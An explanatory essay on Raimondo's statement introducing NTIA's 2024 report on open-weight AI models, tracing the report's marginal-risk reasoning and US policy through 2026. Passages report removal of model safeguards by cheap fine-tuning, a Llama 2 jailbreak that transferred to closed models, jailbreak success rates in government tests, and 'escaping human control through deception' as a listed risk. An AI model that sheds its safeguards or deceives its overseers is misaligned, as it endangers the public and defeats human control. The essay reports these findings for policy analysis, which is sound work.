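# Gina Raimondo's statement on the 2024 US report on open-weight AI models

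## Raimondo's statement and the report it introduced

Gina Raimondo was US Secretary of Commerce under President Biden. On 30 July 2024, an agency in her department, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), published a report to the President on powerful AI models that anyone can download. The agency, which advises the President on telecommunications and information policy, had to say whether the government should restrict such releases. It advised against restrictions for now and asked the government to monitor the risks instead. Raimondo presented the report in a two-sentence statement and credited it with "embracing openness" while preparing the government for "potential challenges ahead".

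### What a developer gives away with the weights

An AI model's weights are a very long series of numbers that determine how it turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output. Developers train the model on many examples, adjusting the weights until it behaves roughly as intended. A company can then keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send questions through a website or a programming interface, or it can publish the weights, which makes the model "open-weight".

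NTIA's *Background* chapter explains that once a model's weights are published, users can adapt it to purposes its developer never had in mind. They usually do this by fine-tuning, a further round of training on new data, which takes far less skill, money and computing power than building a model from scratch. A group in Taiwan can fine-tune a model to work better in the local language, while someone else can remove the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests and then share the altered copy.

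The developer also loses control of the model and can no longer see what people do with it. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, can take a file down, but people who already have the file can keep sharing it. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7b model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls it. Because users can run an open-weight model on their own machines, a hospital can process patient records with one without showing them to the developer, but people can also misuse the model without the developer seeing it.

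Users can also bypass the safeguards on closed models, either with carefully worded prompts or through fine-tuning, which some companies sell as a service. NTIA still found that open-weight models have significantly fewer safeguards overall, and the developer of a closed model can at least revoke a user's access.

"Open source" differs from "open-weight", although most people in this debate use the terms interchangeably. Travis Hall, the NTIA official who oversaw the report, explained at a think-tank event in March 2024 that a model consists of code and training data as well as weights (CSIS, *Surveying the Future of U.S. Open Foundation Model Policy*, 2024). Open source is a licensing regime that grew up around software, and a company can post weights without adopting it. Aviya Skowron of EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory that publishes open-source models, told the same audience that an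 open-source licence leaves users free to do what they like with the product. Many AI licences restrict use. A company that publishes a model's weights but forbids certain uses and withholds the training data has released an open-weight model that is not open source in the older software sense.

A developer can also take a middle course, such as giving the weights only to vetted researchers, or releasing a model in stages and watching for problems at each one. Alan Davidson, who led NTIA, called this a "gradient of openness" in prepared remarks for the March event, *National Security and Open Weight Models* (2024), and hoped it would give policymakers more options than a choice between open and closed.

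### What the President asked for

The report did not deal with every open-weight model. Its subject was the "dual-use foundation model", a term that Biden defined in *Executive Order 14110* (2023), in the Federal Register. A model qualifies if it meets all of these conditions:

- its training data are broad, and it generally learns by self-supervision, that is, from the data themselves and not from labels that people have added;
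- it has at least tens of billions of parameters (for practical purposes, weights);
- it is useful across a wide range of contexts;
- it performs very well, or would after easy modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, national economic security, or public health or safety.

The order gives three examples of such tasks: making it substantially easier for non-experts to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automatically finding and exploiting software flaws to carry out powerful cyberattacks; and escaping human control through deception. Adding safeguards to a model does not exclude it from the definition.

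Hall said in March 2024 that few models met it, only those at "the bleeding edge". The size condition was already becoming outdated. NTIA pointed out in the finished report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), that Meta's Llama 3 8B had too few parameters to qualify, yet beat the much larger Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks.

Section 4.6 of the order concerns dual-use models whose weights are widely available. Biden saw "substantial benefits to innovation, but also substantial security risks" in these models, and gave the removal of safeguards as an example of a risk. He gave the Secretary of Commerce until 26 July 2024 (270 days) to consult the public and send him a report with policy and regulatory recommendations. The consultation had to cover the dangers of fine-tuning, the benefits to research (including AI safety research), and possible voluntary,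 regulatory and international ways of managing these dangers and benefits.

The Secretary was to do this "through" the Assistant Secretary for Communications and Information, a title Davidson also held, and in consultation with the Secretary of State. Raimondo therefore had the formal duty while NTIA did the work, which explains some of the later confusion over who said what.

### From the request for comment to publication

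NTIA opened the consultation on 21 February 2024 with a request for comment. The agency asked about degrees of openness, how the risks and benefits of open weights compare with those of closed models, and the government's role in guiding, supporting or restricting releases. Comments were due by 27 March. On 5 April, NTIA (2024) announced that it had received 332 written comments.

Raimondo took part directly in the consultation once, when she moderated a roundtable on open models. The Department of Commerce's *Readout of Secretary Raimondo's Meeting with Stakeholders on Open AI Models* (2024) is undated, but the meeting almost certainly took place in March 2024. The readout is missing from a listing of the department's *Press releases* that runs to about the end of February, and a trade magazine had printed the guest list by 27 March.

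The large AI developers Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI attended, as did the data company Scale AI, the benchmarking consortium MLCommons and the venture capital firm Greylock. The other attendees named in the readout are the Center for Democracy & Technology, Demos, Upturn, RAND and Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. The readout does not name Hugging Face, Mistral or EleutherAI, whose work depends on open weights more than most of the guests' work does, but the list may be incomplete.

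The discussion covered national security, accountability, ways of evaluating models, and the "marginal" risks and benefits of openness, meaning those that open weights add beyond closed models and other existing technologies. Raimondo's own remarks survive only in paraphrase. According to the Department of Commerce, she spoke about understanding the full range of benefits and risks, and about policy that would manage "security and societal risks" while keeping the benefits to innovation, safety research and competition.

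CDO Magazine, which printed the guest list, wrongly treated the roundtable and Davidson's think-tank appearance as one event in *NTIA Seeks Feedback on "Risks and Benefits" of Open-Weight AI Models* (2024), and put Raimondo on the think-tank panel. The panelists were Hall, Skowron, Steve Lang of the State Department and Steve Kelly, a former National Security Council official. The article also presented the roundtable's agenda as points Raimondo had made, which goes further than the readout.

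NTIA published the report on 30 July, four days after the order's deadline. The report recommends that the government not restrict the wide availability of weights for dual-use foundation models for now. It says the government should collect and evaluate evidence of the risks and stay able to act on it, if necessary by restricting certain classes of future models.

### The July statement, phrase by phrase

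In the press release in which NTIA (2024) announced the report, Raimondo said the administration was "pulling every lever" to "maximize the promise of AI while minimizing its risks". This general line could have introduced almost any AI policy document that year, and it fits this report badly. Restriction is one of the levers, and NTIA had just advised against using it. "Minimizing" is also too strong a word for what NTIA proposed, which was that the government intervene only once the added risks of open weights substantially outweigh the added benefits. A government that follows that rule accepts a good deal of risk for the sake of the benefits.

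She then called the report "a roadmap for responsible AI innovation and American leadership". NTIA described it more modestly as "high-level guidance and considerations". The appendix uses an example about AI-assisted weapons to illustrate how officials might reach a decision, but NTIA said it was not proposing actual thresholds there. The report does include American leadership among the possible benefits of the course NTIA chose.

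People remember Raimondo's phrase "embracing openness", which has some basis in the report but makes NTIA's choice sound more favorable to openness than it was. NTIA compared three policies: restricting weights, monitoring the field while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. It chose monitoring, so on that comparison alone the phrase describes a policy that NTIA turned down. NTIA also listed serious drawbacks to promoting openness, including that incentives for it "may well exacerbate many of the risks". However, it recommended that the government support openness "in ways that enhance its benefits", and suggested subsidies for open models as one means.

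The rest of the sentence covers the other half of the recommendation, how the government can "prepare for and adapt to potential challenges ahead". Raimondo does not mention that this preparation includes possible restrictions on weights, or that the report is about weights. The words "potential" and "ahead" also place all the challenges in the future. Much of the report is about the future, but NTIA also recorded harm that was already happening, such as the use of small open-weight models to make sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented. Those models fall well below the size in Biden's definition, which may be why the summary omits them. Still, Davidson had told his audience in March that the risks of AI were "not just risks in the future".

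### Five months earlier

Raimondo's language had been sharper in February, when NTIA opened the consultation with the press release *NTIA Solicits Comments on Open-Weight AI Models* (NTIA, 2024). In it, she described AI as an accelerator of what people can already do. She said it offered great opportunity in the right hands, "but in the wrong hands, it can pose a threat to public safety". She invited comment on how access to weights might affect "our society and our national security", and called the consultation an early step towards safety, security and trust.

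Neither public safety nor national security appears in the July statement. Only the general word "risks" remains.

Raimondo's summary left out the two concerns she had named at the start of the consultation. The report would have supported a sentence on either, as NTIA's review of risks and benefits included a part on public safety and another on geopolitics. Still, two short press quotations cannot show that she had changed her mind. Her February warning was about AI in general and did not single out open weights, and she raised national security as a question for commenters. An official also has reason to explain why a subject matters when opening a consultation, and to stress the benefits when presenting a recommendation against restrictions.

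### Davidson's words and NTIA's

Unlike Raimondo, Davidson named the source of the danger in the press release, referring to "risks from the wide availability of model weights for the largest AI models". In an interview for Axios' *NTIA head weighs in on the open source debate* (2024), he said the government had taken a "monitor, but not mandate approach" because it could not yet measure the marginal risk of open systems very precisely. He added that requirements might eventually prove necessary. He told the Associated Press that there had been "a strong narrative about risk" a year earlier, and that the report reflected "a more balanced view".

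That last remark, by Davidson, is the closest any official came on 30 July to announcing a change of outlook. The Associated Press story, O'Brien (2024), *White House says there's no need to restrict 'open source' AI*, does not quote Raimondo. It credits the report to the White House, although the White House was the recipient. It gives only half of the central finding, that the evidence was "not sufficient" to justify restrictions. NTIA also found the evidence insufficient to show that restrictions would never be appropriate. The agency's own press release and accompanying fact sheet omit this second half too.

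The two documents also differ on what NTIA had recommended. According to the press release, the government should "refrain from immediately restricting" open weights "in the largest AI systems". In the fact sheet, NTIA (2024) wrote that the government should refrain from restricting them "for currently available systems". The press release limits the advice in time, while the fact sheet limits it to models already available. If a company had finished a far more capable model in September 2024 and wanted to publish the weights, the press release's advice would arguably still have applied, but the fact sheet's would not.

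NTIA advised against restricting dual-use foundation models generally "at this time", but kept open the option of restricting "certain future classes of model weights". The fact sheet's version concedes less than it appears to. Many of the systems available in July 2024 already had their weights on the internet, where a restriction could have done little because nobody can recall a downloaded file. A restriction could still have affected unreleased models, but the fact sheet contained no promises to developers about those.

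## How openness was weighed against national security

NTIA judged open-weight models by their marginal risk, meaning how much danger releasing the weights adds to what already exists. A model can be quite dangerous and still carry a small marginal risk, for instance if people can already download something equally dangerous.

### The test for a marginal risk

A risk counts as marginal in NTIA's analysis only if it meets three conditions:

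- it is greater from dual-use foundation models with open weights than from those with closed weights;
- it is greater than the risk from other technology, including search engines and AI models too small to meet Biden's definition;
- it comes from weights that developers have yet to publish, over and above the risk from weights already available.

The agency measured benefits in the same way, and reported that public commenters generally accepted the approach.

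Email fraud is one example. Suppose a company is about to publish the weights of a large new model that writes very convincing messages. The figures below are invented.

| What the fraudsters use | People deceived per 1,000 emails |
|---|---|
| Ordinary software | 10 |
| A small AI model, below the size in Biden's definition | 14 |
| A closed model | 16 |
| The best open-weight model already available | 19 |
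| The new open-weight model | 20 |

Fraudsters deceive 20 people with the new model, compared with 14 with the small model and 16 with a closed one, whose provider can refuse suspicious requests and shut down accounts. If the government stopped the company from publishing the new model, they would still deceive 19 people with the older model, whose weights they can already download. The marginal risk of publishing is therefore one more person deceived.

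NTIA considered the comparison with existing open weights most relevant when judging a restriction. It also suggested better email filters, which could protect people from fraudsters whichever model they used.

The agency cautioned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model. If the new model in the example deceived 19 people, like the older one, its marginal risk would be zero, but 19 people would still lose their money. The test shows only whether open weights deserve stricter treatment than the alternatives. NTIA wanted the government to manage the risks of both open and closed models, possibly by different means. Small increases in risk can also add up. Ten releases that each add one victim would add ten in total, even if no single release looks alarming, and the three conditions include no rule for totalling these increases.

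Officials would have no set figures to consult. NTIA conceded that risks meeting all three conditions are difficult to assess, because researchers mostly study models that developers have already released. These studies provide a baseline but can't measure how much risk a future release would add. Officials might therefore get the evidence for restricting a model only after its release.

### Weapons and cyberattacks

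NTIA's *Public Safety* chapter describes two ways open weights could add to the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are available to people who could neither build an advanced model nor get around a closed model's safeguards, and altered copies can spread without the developer's knowledge. The agency also cited an experiment in which Gade and colleagues removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 13B for less than $200 without reducing its performance.

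However, NTIA wrote that no current model, open or closed, offered "uplift" (extra help) on these tasks beyond what people could find on the internet. This was probably the most important security finding in the report, and NTIA gave little evidence for it. A few paragraphs earlier, the agency had said it was unclear how the information from open models compared with that from closed models and search engines. The footnote to the finding cites only a possible counterexample, AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. Nearby, NTIA did cite a RAND experiment that provides some support. Teams planning a simulated biological attack did no better with a language model than with the internet alone.

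The agency worried more about future models, especially any trained on confidential or specialist data. It also singled out biological design tools, which scientists use to understand and design proteins, DNA and the like. Unlike language models, which mostly pass on existing information, these tools may produce something new. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told NTIA that within a month of the release of Evo, a model of DNA, someone had fine-tuned it on data from viruses that infect humans. The Center wrote that a developer's decision to leave out dangerous capabilities was therefore "far from final".

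Making such weapons also takes materials, equipment and laboratory skill, so information may not be the main obstacle. NTIA wanted experts to judge how much open models help with the whole process.

On cyberattacks, the agency again found the marginal risk unclear. Criminals with few resources had been getting better tools for years, including free ones that don't rely on open-weight models, and skilled hackers might not change their methods to use a new model. NTIA thought phishing and similar deception might be the most significant near-term risk. It noted that attackers may have used Llama 2 to help steal login details, and warned that open models could lead to more attacks than the police can handle.

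According to the notes, researchers found a way around Llama 2's safeguards that also worked on two closed models, GPT-4 and Claude. Attackers can develop a method on open weights and then use it on closed models, so an open release can make closed models less safe too. Officials will miss this added risk if they compare open and closed models only after the release.

Defenders also use open models. Companies can fine-tune them to detect attacks, and security teams can use them to imitate an attacker's methods. NTIA expected models that are good at finding software flaws to also help people fix them. But it saw this benefit as limited because many developers do their most effective defensive research internally.

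The argument that open weights help safety research was stronger. Academics and non-profits that cannot afford to train a large model can study the inner workings of an open one, and outside auditors can check a developer's claims about it. NTIA judged access to weights necessary for most useful testing, though not enough for the most thorough kind. As an example, it noted that scientists had already used Llama 2 to study reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its further training. But it warned that some developers could use the same weights with no regard for safety.

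### Rival states and allies

The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to make it harder for rivals that NTIA called "countries of concern" to develop powerful AI for military use. If an American company publishes a model's weights, those countries can skip much of the training, since the company has already paid for the computing, and spend the savings on other things. They can also learn from the model's design. NTIA reported that leading laboratories had already used Llama 2's architecture and training process to build models with similar capabilities.

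Governments could also use open-weight models for military and intelligence purposes without the American developer's knowledge. Some foreign actors were already experimenting with this. NTIA again described the added risk as unknown. It could not say how much American open models contributed to rivals' military research, or how far those countries would have got without them.

OpenAI argued for keeping models closed by citing its own experience. It said in its comment that it had disrupted hackers linked to foreign states who were using ChatGPT, which was possible partly because they had to reach the model through its servers. NTIA pointed out that these adversaries had used a closed model even though open ones were available. The provider of a closed model can stop such users, but only if it detects them.

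The agency weighed these risks against diplomatic and commercial benefits. South Korea, Taiwan, the Philippines, France and Poland supported open models, and cooperation on them could strengthen their ties with the United States. Developing countries that could use American open models might rely less on those from rival states. Wide use of American models would also give the United States more influence over international norms for AI. However, NTIA cautioned that applications built on American weights would not necessarily preserve democratic values.

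### A recommendation without a verdict

NTIA concluded its review by writing that models were changing too quickly to determine whether the marginal risks of open weights outweighed the benefits. It also could not settle narrower questions, such as whether open weights help cyberattackers more than defenders.

"Embracing openness" therefore describes the agency's recommendation better than its findings. Uncertainty about whether the benefits outweigh the risks does not by itself favor leaving weights unrestricted. It could also support caution, because a release is permanent, while the government can lift a restriction later. To reach its recommendation, NTIA also had to put the burden of proof on those who wanted restrictions, which it said "should require significant evidence of risk".

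The agency reasoned that a ban would hold back the research that might settle the question, and could drive investment and talent to countries with looser rules. It also placed its advice in a long American tradition of supporting wide access to digital technology. The research argument was good for the models of 2024, if they gave no extra help with weapons. It is much weaker for a model whose first serious misuse could kill many people, because the evidence would come too late to be useful.

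### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the export-control agency in Raimondo's department, published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) on 15 January 2025, five days before Biden left office. Most of this regulation, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, concerned chips, but it also introduced controls on model weights.

Exporters would need a licence to send abroad the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security used the amount of computing as a rough measure of a model's capability. Officials would refuse licences for most destinations by default. Companies based in the United States or in 18 listed places, mostly close allies, could use an exemption if they met security conditions, but not for exports to places such as China.

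The Bureau of Industry and Security cited NTIA's report when it said that open-weight models needed no licence. It said it knew of no open-weight model above the computing threshold, and that the best open models were less powerful than the best closed ones. It also determined that the economic and social benefits of publishing weights "currently outweigh the risks".

NTIA had said six months earlier that it could not reach this conclusion. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave familiar reasons for it, such as independent safety research and the use of open models in translation software, but reported no new measurement of the risks. Its judgment covered only the open models available at the time, which trailed the leading closed ones, so it was narrower than the judgment NTIA had declined to make. Still, the Bureau endorsed openness more firmly than anything in the report Raimondo had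 presented.

As written, the rule could require a company with a closed model above the threshold to get a licence to store the weights in a single foreign data center, but the exemption would let the company publish the same weights worldwide without one. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified its control of closed weights partly by warning that a terrorist group that obtained them could gain permanent access to the model's capabilities. Publication would give the group the same access. The agency answered that no open model above the threshold yet existed, and that the government would keep monitoring the risks as NTIA had proposed.

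In one respect, the rule turned the marginal-risk test into law. It exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, because nobody has a reason to steal weights that are worse than the ones they can download. The licensing threshold would therefore have risen with each more capable open release. The exemption was not limited to American releases, so a strong Chinese open model could have exempted less powerful American closed models from licensing.

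Companies never had to comply with the rule. The compliance deadline was 15 May 2025, but on 13 May the Department of Commerce, by then under President Trump, announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

### Two premises that have changed

The statement that no model offered extra help with weapons was already in doubt when Raimondo left office. In the Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that models below its threshold "have shown concerning capabilities". It added that experts across the government expected the next generation of models to significantly lower the barriers to threatening activities.

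Developers of closed models soon acted on the same concern. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make such weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent in July. Neither company said it had proved that its model gave this help.

For open weights, the evidence from 2025 was more reassuring. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger one as an attacker might and found that it still fell short of the company's "high" level of biological and cyber capability. But NTIA expected open models to match leading closed ones within months or years, and more than a year has passed since its 2024 report. The 2024 finding is no longer a safe basis for policy on new releases, though this does not mean that every capable open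 model is dangerous.

Who makes the best open models has also changed. In 2024, NTIA wrote that many American open models were more advanced than most closed models from other countries. The leading open-weight model is now Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *China blows past America on AI*. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* explains that many Chinese companies publish their weights to win users at home and abroad.

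The evidence is mixed on whether this confirms NTIA's fear that rivals would build on American weights. Chinese laboratories have also used distillation, training a model on the outputs of another one. Brookings finds that distillation does not fully explain their progress, and points to innovations in their published research. Distillation needs only a model's outputs, so closing the weights does not prevent it.

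China's lead weakens one argument for restricting American weights. Chinese laboratories, and anyone else who can download the Chinese model Kimi K3, gain little from an American model that is worse. NTIA had warned that the risks would persist if other capable countries did not adopt similar restrictions. But an American release that surpassed the best Chinese models would still add to what criminals and governments can do.

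The argument about allies and worldwide use has become more pressing, since countries that want open models now have a strong alternative to American ones. *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Daniels and Dohmen, 2026) notes that the U.S. and Chinese governments have both published AI action plans that call for open models, and describes this as a shift for the United States away from closed models. The shift was less abrupt in government policy, because NTIA had recommended support for openness in 2024.

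Neither China nor the United States has settled its approach to open models. Chinese authorities have reportedly met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, according to a commentary from the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. The commentator urges the United States to respond by releasing more open models. The White House and Congress are considering proposals to ban or severely limit models like Kimi K3, the Washington Examiner reports. The case for worrying about the most capable open models has become stronger since 2024, but restricting only American developers would achieve less.

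Raimondo (2026) returned to the rivalry with China in a *TIME* article published on 1 October. *Why the U.S. Must Simultaneously Compete—and Cooperate—With China on AI* argued that the United States should "outcompete China on the technology itself" while working with China on the risks. Those two aims do not settle whether American companies should publish their model weights. Publishing them could win users around the world, but it would also give China the technology.

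## Monitoring with the option to restrict

NTIA was unsure whether open weights did more harm than good, so it needed a policy that the government could defend either way. Its three options were restriction, monitoring and the promotion of openness.

### The three policies

NTIA described many ways the government could restrict open weights. It could ban developers from publishing certain weights, control exports of them, license the firms that receive them, or require staged releases. Such rules might keep a model trained on biological data away from people who want to make weapons. But they could also hold back research and investment, and they could face constitutional challenges. According to NTIA's *Policy approaches*, some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, as some courts have held for open-source software. NTIA thought that restrictions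 based on a model's dangerous ability, such as evading human control, would face fewer legal challenges than those based on expression.

Promoting openness could mean leaving developers alone or helping them, for instance through government purchasing rules. This would burden companies least, and NTIA hoped it might help academics regain ground lost to private companies in AI research. But the government would learn less about the risks and have fewer ways to reduce them. If an open model made new biological or cyber threats possible, anyone from a foreign state to an amateur could use it.

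Monitoring would require specialists in many government agencies, and companies would have to report on their models. Compulsory disclosures could expose trade secrets. NTIA acknowledged that a badly run program could use a lot of public money without reducing the risks much.

NTIA chose monitoring anyway, because it would produce better evidence than a ban and leave the government free to restrict weights later. But the government can't wait indefinitely, since a restriction works best before a dangerous ability appears in an open model.

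### Collect, evaluate, act

NTIA's *Recommendations* chapter describes monitoring in which the government would collect evidence about models, compare it with thresholds chosen in advance, and act if the risks were high enough.

To collect the evidence, the government would standardize tests, pay for research and, where it had the authority, require audits of some closed models. The plan depended on studying closed models because they were the most capable, and open models tended to gain the same abilities later. Officials could therefore test a closed model for early warning of risks from future open ones. NTIA called this kind of measurement a leading indicator. It expected help from the US AI Safety Institute, a testing body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The institute planned to test leading models before and after release.

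Officials' warning time depends on the "policymaking runway", NTIA's term for the time between a capability appearing in leading closed models and in open ones. If a closed model can carry out a new kind of cyberattack in January and an open model can do the same in July, officials have six months to notice, agree on a response and put it into effect. NTIA wanted the government to keep measuring this interval.

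For each risk, specialists would maintain at least one indicator, a threshold for it, and a list of possible responses. An indicator could be technical, such as an AI agent's ability to affect its surroundings, or social, such as how widely people use a system. NTIA listed ten factors that could help officials decide which models to watch, including the training data, the computing power used, and performance on particular tasks.

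Crossing a threshold would lead officials to consider stepping in, but would not automatically lead to a restriction. They could choose anything from a complete ban on distributing a model to a rule that the public may use it only through a company's servers. NTIA expected that measures unrelated to the weights, such as controls on physical materials or on data about weapons, would often work better. It also proposed a lighter step, in which the government would decide which models needed testing before their developers released the weights, and would publish the results where possible.

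### The appendix's example

In an appendix, NTIA examined the risk that AI would let more people make a weapon. Evaluators would find out how much expertise a person needs to make the weapon with the model's help, and how easily they can get the materials. The evaluators would then look up the options in a grid, paraphrased here.

| Source of the materials | Average person | Specialized bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Specialized master's degree | Specialized doctorate |
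|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local store or internet search | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialty supplier, no legal restrictions | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Materials |
| Specialty supplier, light regulation | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Do nothing |
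| Specialty supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | Do nothing | Do nothing |

"Models" refers to restrictions on certain classes of models, covering both open weights and access to closed models. "Materials" refers to restrictions on access to specific materials, and "fine-tuning" refers to security controls on customers who fine-tune closed models with data such as biological data.

Suppose tests show that someone with a specialized master's degree could use a language model to make a weapon from materials that a specialty supplier sells without legal restrictions. Officials should then consider restricting either that class of models or the materials. If the materials were already heavily regulated, the response to the same model would be "do nothing", so a law on chemical sales could remove the case for restricting model weights.

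Restricting models is an option in 11 of the grid's 16 cells, which is a lot for a report that Raimondo credited with "embracing openness". In two of those cells it is the only option, because a hobbyist or an ordinary adult could make the weapon even though the law already regulates the materials heavily. But NTIA offered the grid only as an illustration, and the agency in charge could decline to recommend any of the options. The decision also depends on whether open weights add to the danger that closed models already pose and what benefits would be lost through a restriction, neither of which the grid shows.

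### Two weaknesses NTIA admitted

NTIA wrote that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively. Officials therefore still had to build the system NTIA recommended, and the case for leaving weights unrestricted depended partly on their doing so.

The report also acknowledged that evidence of a danger might emerge only after developers had built or released a model that posed it. Officials still have time to make policy if that model is closed, but it is too late if the model is open. The plan therefore worked only as long as closed models stayed ahead of open ones and the government could examine them.

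### A new President and a new plan

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than six months after NTIA sent Biden its report. The revocation removed some of the means of carrying out the report's recommendations, though it did not withdraw the report, which was only advice. NTIA had cited the order's provision for collecting safety-test results from developers of certain powerful models as a significant step towards better evidence. It had also wanted the government to build on the order's hiring drive for AI experts.

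In June 2025, the Department of Commerce renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The center continued to test models and gave more attention to foreign ones.

In July 2025, the White House published an AI Action Plan that came closer to promoting openness than NTIA had. It described open models as valuable to startups and researchers and as a possible source of American influence abroad, and left developers to decide whether to publish their weights. The plan gave NTIA the new job of working with businesses and others to encourage smaller companies to adopt open models, and assigned CAISI to evaluate leading models for national security risks and to study Chinese ones. Monitoring was still government policy, but the plan set no threshold at which officials would reconsider their support for open weights.

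### Testing Chinese models

In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek behind American models in both performance and security. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

In July 2026, about a week after Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute published early results on the model's hacking ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026) describes one test, which measured whether a model could develop a complete attack when given a software flaw. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen,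 2026).

A less reassuring result followed on 17 September, when CAISI named GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that the model was good at building complete cyberattacks on its own, and that simple techniques defeated its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. They wrote for Anthropic, which sells competing closed models, but CAISI's finding supports their view that GLM-5.3 was unusually capable.

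Anthropic had announced the first model with this ability, the closed Claude Mythos Preview, about five months earlier, which served as a warning of the open one, much as NTIA had expected. Anthropic used the interval to give selected defenders access to Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. NTIA had included this kind of preparation, making likely targets harder to attack, among the alternatives to restricting weights. A restriction on American developers would not have stopped Zhipu.

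CAISI's tests continued the government's monitoring by providing evidence about what open models can do, but this was only part of NTIA's plan. NTIA also wanted officials to compare such evidence with thresholds, weigh the benefits and have responses ready. No federal agency appears to have published such thresholds for open weights. The AI Diffusion Rule had a numerical limit, but it applied to closed weights, and the government never enforced it.

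### The runway in December 2026

The government does not appear to publish regular measurements of the policymaking runway either, so the best figures come from outside researchers. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took open models' scores on a general index of AI progress and found the day a publicly available closed model first reached each score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

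These figures grow by a day every day until a better open model appears. NTIA's runway ends when the open model arrives. It lasted 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November. By the same method, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024, a week before NTIA published its report. Other major releases took longer, including DeepSeek-R1 at 130 days and Kimi K3 at 95. These lags do not show the runway shrinking steadily since 2024, when it was already short.

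Sixty-four days is very little time for a government. Biden allowed 270 days just for the report on open weights. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so officials who could test those models would have more time.

The gap also depends on the ability being measured. Mozilla put Chinese open models four months behind, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Barry found that GLM-5.3 scored about as well in cybersecurity as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported that result in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October.

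### Export controls on closed models

The government showed in June 2026 that it could restrict a model quickly. On 12 June, the Department of Commerce used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. Trump also issued an executive order in June calling for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government had created one in practice.

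NTIA had named export-control law as one possible basis for restricting open weights. The Department of Commerce applied that law to closed models, where a restriction is much easier to enforce and reverse. Anthropic, for example, could cut off its customers in June and reconnect them in July.

Early access to closed models could also give policymakers up to a month more to prepare, which is close to what NTIA had in mind. But outsiders cannot tell whether officials compare the results with any thresholds. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

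### Calls for American open models

Other officials wanted more American open models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the administration supported open-source AI, but he threatened sanctions against Chinese developers if they had stolen American companies' intellectual property. Officials had already distanced themselves from a report that they were considering a complete ban on Chinese open models, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). In September, Bessent told Congress that developing more open-source AI in America was key to countering China, according to Revell's *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China* (2026).

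Congress was already considering ways to do this. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill to promote American open-source models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones. In November, two senior House Republicans urged Trump to back low-cost American models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*.

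The White House had not made open weights a clear priority in its national security planning. In August it published a technology strategy that named 15 critical areas, including AI, but did not mention open weights or open-source software. Stan (2026) pointed out in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that the strategy's lists were not meant to be complete and that the White House still had to produce a separate AI plan.

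### The House report on Chinese models

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The committees had requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), they also examined whether American policy left companies to choose between expensive American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones.

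The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner found that Chinese open models were already widely used across the American economy, that much of this use was hard to track, and that the United States had no open alternative at a competitive price and performance. The chairmen compared this to American networks' reliance on Huawei and ZTE equipment, which Congress later funded a $5 billion program to replace. They expected AI models to be harder to remove because companies can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products.

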